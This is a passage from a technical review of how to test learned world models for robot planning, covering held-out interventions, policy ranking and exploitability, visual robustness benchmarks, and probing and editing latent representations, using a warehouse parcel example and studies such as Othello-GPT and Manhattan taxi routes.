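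Hiding four objects raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 21 points. This is good evidence that masking gives the question-answering system more useful predictions about interactions, but weaker evidence that the world model can simulate an intervention, because the world model only extended the original video. A separate network, trained on CLEVRER's questions, produced the answers. Nam and colleagues use "causal" to describe predictive dependencies that remain stable under masking, and they do not claim to have identified true causes.

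Masking also cannot improve what the slots contain, because Causal-JEPA keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the predictor. If the slot for a parcel lacks its weight, hiding other slots will not add it. Masking also adds no new physical behaviour to the training data. Under gentle driving, a hidden parcel moves with the robot whatever it weighs, so the predictor can fill in its path without using the label. *Do-JEPA* gets its training signal from real interventions instead of masking, on the premise that interventions can identify causal variables that observations leave ambiguous.

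### Broad data instead of built-in structure

The opposing view is that a large model trained on enough varied data needs no built-in graph. Zidan and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2, Genie and Cosmos, large pretrained models from Meta, DeepMind and NVIDIA, as evidence that training at scale can produce simulators useful for robot planning and interactive environments. This is consistent with the theory, because an ordinary predictor can learn the effects of interventions correctly when the data have full coverage and no confounding. Madapathi accepts this argument and expects structure to help mainly when data are scarce or the actions are unlike those in training.

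The results at different data sizes fit that expectation. On three of the 10-variable networks, the structured model's prediction error after a single-variable action was 0.014 with 500 training steps and 0.007 with both 2,000 and 10,000. The best unstructured model's error fell from 0.035 to 0.016 and then to 0.010, so more data closed most of the gap. In planning with two-variable actions, which were absent from training, more records of one-variable actions did not close the gap. Between 500 and 10,000 steps, the structured model's violation score fell from 0.29 to 0.10, and that of the best unstructured model without the do-wrapper fell from 0.48 to 0.27.

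Broad data would include those combinations, but collecting it can take many trials. If ten yes-or-no conditions each matter, a modeller who wants 100 trials of every combination needs 102,400 trials. If each variable has at most two causes, getting 100 trials for each conditional probability takes at most 4,000, and fewer if one trial provides data for several variables. A large network may also need far fewer than 102,400 because it can find regularities itself, including the separate mechanisms a designer would build in. The wrong structure can do more harm than good, as the learned latent variables did in Madapathi's test.

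The performance gap between models is smaller on realistic images or traffic. The unstructured Transformer predicted traffic as accurately as SPARTAN. In a robot pushing task, Causal-JEPA performed about as well as DINO-WM, which represents images by patches instead of objects. Causal-JEPA's main advantage was efficiency, as it used about 1% as many input features and planned more than eight times as fast.

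None of these experiments trained an unstructured world model on data as broad as that used for V-JEPA 2 or Cosmos, so they do not show whether scale can replace structure. A fair comparison would train structured and unstructured models on the same broad data, with the same combinations of actions and conditions held out.

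## Testing predictions under interventions held out of training

A tester who holds out hard braking on a wet floor from training learns how well a model predicts the outcome of that one combination, but the sufficiency requirement covers every intervention in the stated class, and no tester can try them all.

### What a sample can show

Suppose the tester draws 300 interventions at random and the model's prediction is acceptable every time. If the model failed on a share p of the interventions this sampling rule produces, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)^300. For p = 0.01 this is 0.049, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

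The limit on the failure rate applies only to interventions drawn by the rule that produced the sample. If the rule picks braking forces on a dry floor, no number of successes limits the failure rate on a wet one. The limit also assumes that interventions will occur as often in use as the rule draws them. If one draw in 1,000 is a hard stop with a heavy parcel, 300 draws have a 74% chance of including none, yet a planner may later choose that manoeuvre every day.

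When outcomes are random, checking a single prediction also takes several trials. Suppose a model without the label predicts that a heavy parcel topples under hard braking with probability 0.5, but the true probability is 0.9. One toppled parcel is compatible with both. In ten such trials, the probability that at least eight parcels topple is 0.93 if the true rate is 0.9, and 0.05 if it is 0.5.

### Unseen tests, true outcomes and resets

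These tests assume that the tester knows which interventions are new to the model. A modeller can search the gentle-driving records and confirm that they contain no hard stops. But nobody can list every manoeuvre in a very large collection of internet video, and a published test may end up in the next model's training data.

The tester also needs the true outcome of an intervention that was deliberately left out of the records. Someone has to either carry out the intervention, which may break parcels, or use a simulator. If the simulator's toppling rule is wrong, correct predictions would be scored as errors.

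To compare two actions fairly, both must start from the same state. Yu and colleagues note that this is easy in a simulator, difficult on a real robot and sometimes impossible in open settings. They suggest substitutes such as tabletop trials with controlled resets, simulated copies of real scenes, and recorded trips with matching histories. Using recorded trips can bring back confounding if the operators knew something that isn't in their logs.

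### A protocol in steps

Yu and colleagues combine these considerations in a protocol for world models that people intend to use for decisions. It begins with a declaration of the tasks, the kinds of policy, the action interface, the time horizon and the intended use, which amounts to stating most of the intervention class. The tester then assembles four sets of policies:

- behaviour policies, which produced the training data, such as gentle driving;
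- anchor policies, which the tester fixes in advance and which range from weak to strong;
- shifted policies, which lead to situations that are rare in the data, such as frequent hard stops;
- optimised policies, which a planner finds by searching inside the model under test.

Nobody can prepare the optimised policies in advance, because they depend on the model's own errors.

The first interventional test uses branches from matched histories. The tester brings the robot to the same point in the aisle twice with a heavy parcel, brakes gently in one branch and hard in the other, and repeats the comparison until the toppling rates are clear. Hard braking raises the toppling rate by 0.9 for heavy parcels and by 0.1 for light ones. A model that has lost the label predicts an increase of 0.5 for both, which is correct on average but wrong by 0.4 for every parcel. The test compares features that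 matter to the task, such as whether the parcel is upright, instead of pixels. Kim recommends similar tests that replace recorded actions with held-out ones and intervene directly on objects, and adds cases where the effect is delayed.

Predictions can also be tested by rolling out whole policies. In an open-loop test, the model predicts from a real history. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses each action from observations the model has predicted, so errors can accumulate. Suppose the predicted parcel drifts 1 cm to the left at each step. It is 5 cm out of place five steps after a real observation, and half a metre out after 50 closed-loop steps. By then, a policy that steers to keep the parcel centred has been correcting for movement that never happened. According to Yu and colleagues, many models that perform well in open-loop tests degrade sharply in closed-loop ones.

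Closed-loop rollouts also show whether the model ranks policies correctly. In the earlier shortcut example, a parcel earns a reward of 2 if it arrives upright by the shortcut and 1 if it is sent by the ordinary route. The shortcut requires one hard stop. The table compares the real average reward of four policies with their values in two faulty models. One model has lost the label, and the other never predicts that anything will topple.

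| Policy | Real reward | Model without the label | Model in which nothing topples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route for every parcel | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortcut for light parcels only | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut for heavy parcels only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut for every parcel | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Among the four policies, five pairs differ in real reward. The model without the label gives all four policies the same value, so it orders none of these pairs correctly. The model with the label orders two correctly. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of such pairs that a model orders correctly. Mean maximum rank violation is a stricter measure. For each policy, it finds the largest number of places by which the model ranks that policy behind one with lower real reward, then averages these numbers over all policies.

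### Exploitability and calibration

The optimised policies test whether a planner exploits the model's mistakes. The exploitability gap is the value the model predicts for such a policy minus its real value. A planner that uses the model in which nothing topples sends every parcel by the shortcut. The model predicts a value of 2 for this policy, but the real value is 1, so the gap is 1.

A failure rate that looks harmless in a random sample can cause trouble when a planner compares many plans. Suppose a model overrates 0.5% of plans, which a tester with 300 trials could easily miss. If a planner compares 1,000 independently drawn plans, the chance that at least one is overrated is 99%, and an overrated plan is more likely than the others to be chosen. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) may have met this problem in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform and benchmark, with TD-MPC2, a world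 model that learns from rewards and values. Trained only on expert records, TD-MPC2 succeeded in 12% of attempts at a pushing task. They suspect that the planner chose actions unlike those in the records and that these actions caused prediction errors.

A gap of zero does not show that the representation is sufficient. The model without the label gives a planner no basis for choosing among the four policies. If the planner keeps to the ordinary route, the predicted and actual returns are both 1. The best policy earns 1.4, so the planner has a regret of 0.4 per parcel, which reveals the fault. A tester can measure this regret only if someone already knows a better policy.

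A calibration test can miss the same problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, an event happens in half the cases where the model gives it a probability of 0.5. The model without the label is perfectly calibrated under hard braking when there are equal numbers of heavy and light parcels. To detect the problem, the tester would have to check calibration separately for each weight, and so suspect in advance that weight matters.

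Yu and colleagues therefore prefer a profile of scores to a single number. If a leaderboard needs a single number, they propose minimum scores for predicted action effects, calibration and policy ranking, so that a high score elsewhere cannot make up for failing any of them. Their illustrative thresholds for tabletop manipulation require the model to order action effects correctly at least 70% of the time and policies at least 75%. They also ask testers to hide some tasks until the final evaluation and to report confidence intervals.

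For real robots, they offer a reduced version that uses matched branches on a handful of tabletop tasks and three to five anchor policies of clearly different strength. It also checks whether the plans the planner ranks highest work. They acknowledge that this is much weaker evidence. With only three policies there are six possible orders, so random guessing gets the right one a sixth of the time.

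### What published evaluations measure

Yu and colleagues also surveyed about forty works on policy learning, policy evaluation, executable video plans and synthetic training data. The two most common forms of evidence were how closely a model predicted recorded futures and how well a policy performed at the end. About a dozen works checked whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. Papers on real robots almost never included matched branches. Yu and colleagues took these counts from their own tables of metrics and did not audit every appendix, so the exact numbers could change, but the large differences between them are unlikely to disappear.

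Two common measures of a world model are its prediction accuracy on recorded futures and the success of the final policy. Policy success is more useful, but it depends on the reward model, the planner and the data as much as on the world model. Accuracy on recorded futures tests the model only on the behaviour that produced the records, which is one reason for the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described.

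Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work, even when they measured it on that plan's own run. They ran 256 planning trials in each of four settings, from familiar expert trajectories to random ones with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error was higher in the less familiar settings, but within each setting, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

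Realistic video is even weaker evidence. If a toppled parcel would cover only 1% of the image, a model that wrongly draws it upright can still get the other 99% exactly right. A video model may also show the same smooth grasp regardless of the commanded gripper width. Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measured both appearance and usefulness. WorldArena used sixteen video metrics and found that models ranked differently by appearance than by function. RoboWM-Bench found that video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the actions shown.

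### Testing pairs of histories

Sufficiency is defined over pairs of histories, and Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test such pairs directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They consider worlds with a finite number of states, in which each valid action has exactly one result. Two histories that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation is allowed after only one of them, though that continuation may be several actions long.

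"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect-4 to show why checking one action at a time is misleading. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is valid unless its column is full. Suppose a program keeps no record of the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the board has 1,000 rows, this program still predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states.

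The sequence-compression metric measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The sequence-distinction metric uses two histories that lead to different states, and the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after only that history. The Connect-4 program has a recall of zero because it treats all histories alike.

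A model scores poorly on the distinction metric when its state merges histories that it should keep apart, as with heavy and light parcels. A poor score on the compression metric shows that some predictions are wrong, because the model makes different predictions where only one is correct. It does not show that information is missing, since an encoder that stores the whole history keeps all histories apart and is still sufficient.

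Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some models on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after randomly altering the map's distances, and some on random walks. The scores below range from 0 to 1.

| Training routes | Next turn valid | Location readable from the internal state | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
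|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Judged by the first two columns alone, all three models would appear to have learned the map. The researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the valid turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips without detours, 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, and 6% when the chance was 10%. The model trained on random walks completed 51% of its trips when the chance was 75%.

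Training on random walks exposed the model to departures from the best route, which detours also require. That model was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had about forty times as many training tokens. Size alone probably does not explain the difference, because the model trained on altered distances was just as large and had about fourteen times as many tokens as the shortest-route model, but handled detours no better.

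Random slips alone also don't explain the errors. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. They then randomly corrupted correct routes at the same error rate as the model, and the map reconstructed from these was much closer to the real one.

The same pattern appeared in two models of the board game Othello that had scored about equally on earlier tests. The model trained on championship games failed both new metrics and broke down when the researchers forced unusual moves, while the model trained on synthetic games did well. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle in the study but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall.

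Both metrics require a deterministic world and a tester who knows its true states and rules. In the warehouse, hard braking can topple a heavy parcel or leave it standing, so both outcomes are valid continuations for both kinds of parcel. A version for the warehouse would have to compare the probabilities of these outcomes. Vafa and colleagues expect the idea to extend to richer worlds but leave that to later work.

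### When only the colour changes

Repainting an object should not change how it moves, so recolouring a scene can test compression in models that work from images. Maes and colleagues ran such tests on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target position. LeWorldModel and PLDM are JEPA models that learn their own encoders, while DINO-WM uses a fixed pretrained one. The table gives the planning success rate for each model.

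| Condition | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test with expert data | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Robustness test, nothing changed | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Agent's colour changed | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour changed | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour changed | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's size changed | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent's shape changed | 26% | 52% | 18% |

LeWorldModel's success rate fell from about half to 12% when the agent changed colour and to 6% when the background did. Even with the original colours, its success rate in the robustness test was about half, down from 94%, probably because the test used less familiar starting positions and goals. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), an earlier paper on the platform, reports such an effect for DINO-WM, which had a success rate of 94% on expert demonstrations and 12% when the goals came from a random policy's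 trajectories.

The effect of a colour change should therefore be measured against the unchanged robustness test. DINO-WM scored 20% in that test and 18% after the agent changed colour, a loss of only 2 points. Comparing the 18% with its 92% on expert data would wrongly attribute a loss of 74 points to the colour. For LeWorldModel and PLDM, changing colours did cause a large loss. The figures for changed conditions are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 attempts each. If so, 12% and 6% are six successes and three, too few to tell which colour change is worse.

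These failures could occur even if the latent state contains the block's position, because the new colour may put z somewhere the predictor has never been trained. Good results would not have shown that the state is sufficient either, since an encoder that discards a parcel's weight could pass every colour test. The platform can also change mass and friction, and those changes are more like the parcel problem.

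Results also vary by task. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) used OGBench-Cube, a set of simulated tasks with cubes, and found that DINO-WM stayed close to its usual success rate under every change. LeWorldModel performed fairly well when the cube or agent changed, but fell to near 48%, the success rate of a random policy, when the background colour or camera angle changed.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) compares DINO-WM with a variant that uses bisimulation and so discards details that do not affect reward. Over five visual changes, the variant lost an average of 7.8% of its original success rate, while DINO-WM lost 47.6%. The variant's original success rate was lower (0.36 against 0.48), but its average under the changes was higher (about 0.33 against 0.25).

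*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) changed one feature at a time in five simulated houses. New surface materials lowered average success by 21 to 33 points, depending on which house the analysis left out, while no other single change lowered it by more than 10 points. But the effect of new materials varied widely between houses. Success fell from 0.90 to 0.32 in one house and only from 0.96 to 0.87 in another. Each house was tested with only one set of new materials, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the materials from that of the house.

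### Exploring first and answering later

The tests so far start with a trained model. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether an agent can gather the right experience for itself. In its protocol, WorldTest, the agent first explores an environment without any reward, for as long as it likes, and may reset it at any time. The agent knows what type of test will follow but not the details. It then has to act in a modified version of the environment. The protocol scores only the agent's behaviour there, so it can compare people with any kind of program.

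Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. Each has three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- choose the missing part of a partly hidden final frame from six options;
- notice when one of the environment's rules changes, and report the step at which it did;
- reach a target arrangement without being able to reset.

In the second task, a mechanism changes, but the agent only has to detect the change, not predict its effects. The researchers keep some problems private so that they do not leak into training data.

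The researchers tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People scored higher than the models in every environment and on every type of task. Spending more on computation did not reliably improve the models' scores. In 18 of the 43 environments, scores did not rise steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive.

The scoring favoured the people, however. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results. The researchers chose that percentile because some participants made little effort. On a pass-or-fail task, the human score is therefore perfect if five of the twenty succeed. Each model had one attempt, so a model that succeeded a quarter of the time would score 0.25 on average. Part of the gap comes from this difference. The models are also now at least a generation old.

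How the participants explored is more informative for world models in general. People reset every environment at least once, whereas Claude never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. Repeating a sequence from the same start with one action changed is equivalent to a matched branch. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were testing hypotheses, but note that their data do not establish that resets caused the better scores.

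The models received their full interaction history at every step, so no encoder had discarded any information. Their failures must have come from not collecting the necessary experience or not drawing the necessary conclusions from it. Some models detected during the test that their observations contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still answered according to those rules. Failing a held-out test therefore does not prove that a model's representation is insufficient.

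### Physical reasoning and altered scenes

Other benchmarks use questions about videos. Yu and colleagues list IntPhys 2, which shows possible and impossible events; CausalVQA, which has questions about causes and alternatives in real first-person videos; and MVP, which uses pairs of almost identical videos. Pairing makes shortcuts harder to use. If each question has two possible answers and the model must answer correctly for both videos in a pair, guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%.

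Tests that ask a model to classify videos as physically possible or impossible can expose a model that lets objects vanish or pass through one another. They are less useful for checking whether a model has learned the effects of an agent's own actions. Heavy and light parcels can both topple under hard braking, so a model could classify every video of a toppling parcel correctly without having learned how often either kind topples.

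Simulated scenes allow a more direct test. In Ding and colleagues' version, the model had to pick the outcome of an altered state from a set of candidates. How often the model ranks the correct outcome first depends on the other candidates. If these come from unrelated scenes, a rough prediction is enough. Including the outcome of the unaltered scene makes the test harder, because a model that ignores the intervention will choose it.

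The researchers call these tests counterfactual. But in a simulator without chance events, the tests do not check whether a model can carry over the chance events of a particular case. *Counterfactual World Models* did test this, by replaying disturbances.

### Searching for failures

A tester who expects failures to be rare can search for them instead of sampling at random. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for starting conditions that are valid in the environment but make a world model fail. In one Push-T case, only the agent's starting position changed, while the block and goal stayed fixed. The average ratio measuring the block's predicted final distance from the goal rose from 0.941 to 1.110, where higher is worse. The ratio rose in 63 of 64 paired runs, so the failure was systematic.

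An efficient search uses each result to choose the next trial. One standard method fits a statistical model to the failure scores so far, then tries a candidate whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. In the paper's comparison, with 32 trials per search, this method was best at finding the worst 2% of cases when a single factor varied. When several factors varied together, methods that accounted for their interactions did better. Random sampling with 32 draws would include at least one of the worst 2% about 48% of the time.

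A search can show that a particular failure exists, while a random sample can estimate how common failures are under its sampling rule. In a task where the agent has to get through an opening in a wall, 92 of 900 valid configurations produced no crossing. The researchers had prioritized promising configurations, so 10% is not an estimate of how often the model fails in general. A search that finds no failures also doesn't give a 95% confidence limit on the failure rate, because its trials are not a random sample. Neither method tests interventions that the tester left out of the candidates, such as a wet floor.

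A planner that searches for high predicted value, as in the exploitability test, finds plans that the model overrates but never tries those it underrates. For example, the model without the label overstates the risk of braking hard with a light parcel, so a cautious planner always rejects the manoeuvre and the error never causes a failure that would reveal it. A tester can find the error only by carrying out some of the plans that the planner rejects.

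Even a reproducible failure does not reveal its cause. The encoder may have dropped the label, or z may still contain it while the dynamics model does not use it. The model predicts 0.5 for every parcel in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining z itself. In the second case, retraining the dynamics model would be enough to fix the failure.

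## Testing the representation from the inside

To tell whether z has lost the label or the dynamics model doesn't use it, a tester can try to read the weight from z and then change it there.

### Reading the weight, then changing it

To read z, the tester trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts "light" or "heavy" from the latent state halfway down the aisle. The labels recorded at pickup are the correct answers. If the encoder dropped the label, light and heavy parcels lead to the same z, and no probe can score above 50% on new parcels. A score near 100% shows that z still separates light parcels from heavy ones.

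The tester then edits z. If one coordinate is −1 for light parcels and +1 for heavy ones, adding 2 to it turns a light parcel's state into a heavy parcel's. If weight is encoded across many coordinates, the tester can add the average difference between the states of heavy and light parcels at the same point in the aisle. The tester then runs the dynamics model from the edited state to see whether its predictions depend on weight.

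| Can a probe read the weight? | Predicted toppling under hard braking, before and after the edit | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | no weight to edit | the encoder lost the label |
| Yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | the dynamics model ignores the weight |
| Yes | 0.3 and 0.6 | the dynamics model uses the weight but has the wrong rates |
| Yes | 0.1 and 0.9 | none for this manoeuvre |

The edit should also leave the prediction for gentle driving at zero. Otherwise, it may only have disrupted the state in a way that raises the predicted risk under every action.

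A probe can be too simple to recover the weight even when z contains it. Suppose two coordinates have the same sign for heavy parcels and opposite signs for light ones, and each is positive half the time. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, gets at most three of the four sign combinations right. A probe that multiplies the coordinates gets all four right, because the product is positive for heavy parcels and negative for light ones.

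### Decodable, used and sufficient

A successful probe shows that a tester can decode the weight from z, and a successful edit shows that the dynamics model uses it. Neither shows that z is sufficient for a stated intervention class, because both tests cover only the variable the tester chose. A model could pass both tests for weight with an encoder that doesn't distinguish cardboard boxes from plastic ones, which would make z insufficient for any class that includes a wet floor. The edit also covers only the actions the tester tried. If the edited model responds correctly to hard braking, z may still lack information needed to predict a swerve, such as how far off-centre the parcel sits.

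Sufficiency also does not imply use, since the dynamics model can ignore the parcel's weight even when z is sufficient for hard braking. But if z is sufficient, some function can decode the weight from it, because light and heavy parcels have different outcomes under hard braking. A tester can therefore refute sufficiency by finding a light and a heavy parcel with the same z.

Scores between 50% and 100% are easy to overrate. Suppose z holds a noisy copy of the label that is right 80% of the time. For a parcel marked heavy, the best estimate of the probability of toppling is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which gives an expected log loss of 0.573 nats. The loss is 0.693 without the label and 0.325 with a perfect copy, so the noisy copy reduces the loss by only about a third as much as a perfect copy would.

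### Probes that do the work themselves

A powerful probe can score well on a variable that z does not contain. Suppose z contains each parcel's serial number but not its weight, and the same parcels appear in the probe's training and test data. The probe can then memorise which serial numbers belong to heavy parcels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word. They then gave every distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

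| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not help reliably.

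Low selectivity does not prove that the information is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the paper, although the other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. If z contains the serial number, a probe can use it to look up random labels whether or not z also contains the weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

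A probe may also read something that is only correlated with the target. If most heavy parcels travel down aisle 3, a probe for weight can score well by reading the aisle. Shuffling the weight labels among parcels in the same aisle keeps the link between aisle and weight but removes any other information about weight, so a probe trained on the true labels has to beat one trained on the shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control on language models, where the shortcut was a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled counterparts.

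The history also limits what a probe can find. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor, the accuracy possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the accuracy possible from the full input. Suppose 70% of heavy parcels have brown tape and 70% of light ones have blue, so the tape alone predicts weight with 70% accuracy. If half of the labels are smudged, the best possible accuracy from the full history is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%. A probe that scores 75% has recovered (75 − 70)/(85 − 70), or a third, of the accuracy that z could have added beyond the tape.

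Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of several studies and must infer how much the true effects differ between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight that the correct method gives the studies. When the test data changed, the models' prediction error rose by a factor of 12 to 15, and the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The changed data contained less information about the target, so the drop in the raw score did not mean that the representation had become worse.

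### The Othello network

The best-known work combining probing and editing is *Emergent World Representations* by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022). They trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs. The network received only lists of moves and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases. The error rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, so memorisation does not explain the accuracy.

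The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, but about 26% when trained on a network with random weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the common concern that a nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The result from the random network partly answers this, because a probe that could work out the board from any record of the moves should have succeeded there too.

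Editing the network's activations gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe reported a changed square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 that it cannot. The network's rule for finding moves therefore worked on boards unlike any in training. The researchers had to edit several layers in succession because later layers also use unedited information about earlier moves and can undo a change made at one layer.

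Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict a disc's colour, while the network represents whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Colour depends on both the disc's owner and whose turn it is, so a linear probe for colour fails for the same reason as in the example of the two coordinates. A linear probe for the owner classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the original method, with 0.10 errors on average.

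That work largely settled the doubt about the nonlinear probe, but it showed that the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, so the network may use the board alongside some shortcut. These late-game results suggest that the summary of the research in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) is incomplete. That summary describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict moves.

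In Othello, unusually, decoding could establish sufficiency, because the full board and the player to move determine every outcome of every sequence of moves. A representation from which a probe could always recover both would therefore be sufficient for that class of interventions. An accuracy of 99.6% per square falls short, since 23% of boards would contain at least one error if errors on the 64 squares were independent. Even perfect decoding would not establish sufficiency under a rule change that made legal moves depend on earlier moves as well as the current position.

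### Whether an edit lasts

The Othello edits only had to change the next move, but a planner needs an edited state to produce the right future over many steps. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* tested this in a simulation of two discs that move and collide in a square arena. The world model is a recurrent network with a state of 192 numbers. It was trained on ordinary trajectories and on copies in which one velocity component of one disc changed partway through, so it had already seen such velocity changes.

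The researchers took 1,024 pairs of histories that differed only in such a velocity change and subtracted one latent state from the other in each pair. They found the few directions that best captured these differences, then fitted a formula that computes an edit along those directions from the current physical state and a requested velocity change. In the test, they applied the edit once and ran the model for 12 steps without further observations or corrections.

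Four directions were enough, but one or two were not. The researchers then repeated the procedure, without adjusting it, on three newly trained models. The table shows the share of test cases that met all the criteria for accuracy and for leaving other variables unchanged.

| New model | No collisions | Original path includes a collision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Second | 100% | 92.2% |
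| Third | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third model did not meet the required standard for cases without collisions. The researchers had decided in advance that two successes out of three would count as replication. Random edits of the same size did not produce the intended trajectories, and neither did edits meant for the other disc or another time.

The same formula also worked when a request changed both velocity components of a disc, although neither the models' training nor the fitting of the formula had included such double changes. The median success rate was 90.1%, close to the 97.0% the models achieved when they received the changed velocities as an ordinary observation.

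Edits to position failed. All three models used for development passed the basic accuracy test after the edit, but they also passed it with no edit and with a random edit. Without those controls, the researchers could have reported a success.

*Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a second study of the same kind of model, tracked the edit after it entered the state. After one step, only between 0.8% and 13.7% of the difference between the edited and unedited states still lay along the original four directions, so a tester who checked only those directions would conclude that the edit had almost vanished.

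The model had moved the difference to other directions. If a dynamics model rotates a two-number state by 90 degrees at every step, an edit of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) one step later. Its first coordinate is then zero, although nothing is lost. Near a given state, a recurrent model acts on small changes roughly like a linear map, so Chen and Liu could calculate where the four directions should go. The calculated directions captured 86.9% to 97.4% of the difference after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after twelve. A probe can fail for the same reason if a tester trains it on states at pickup and applies it to states halfway down the aisle.

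To check that the moved edit still affected the future, they restarted the model partway through from the unedited state plus the calculated change. Across nine models, the median restart kept 74% to 103% of the original edit's improvement. The result also held for an LSTM, a different kind of recurrent network, but its initial edit came from the model's own state after the changed observation, which a tester would not normally have.

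When Chen and Liu used the linear calculation to predict the full edit's effect on the next eight steps directly, the typical error was between 19% and 116% of the effect, depending on the model and type of case. Edits calibrated on small changes may therefore go wrong when scaled up. The studies do not show that four numbers could replace the 192-number state, because the model needs the rest of the state to carry the edit forward. Both studies used a deterministic world with numerical observations, a much easier setting than one where the model must recover a parcel's weight from a camera image.

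### How a model extrapolates to new tasks

Probing and editing require a tester to find where the network represents a variable. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step with an inductive-bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a few examples. The tester invents small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, fine-tunes the model on each and examines its answers on new inputs.

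For the parcels, one task might assign 1 to heavy ones and 0 to light ones, and another the reverse. After fine-tuning on a few examples, a model that generalises by weight gives two heavy parcels the same answer, whatever the colour of their tape. As in the tests on taxi routes, one score measures whether the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and another measures whether it separates inputs with different states. Those tests examined a fixed model's outputs, whereas this method examines what the model learns from fine-tuning.

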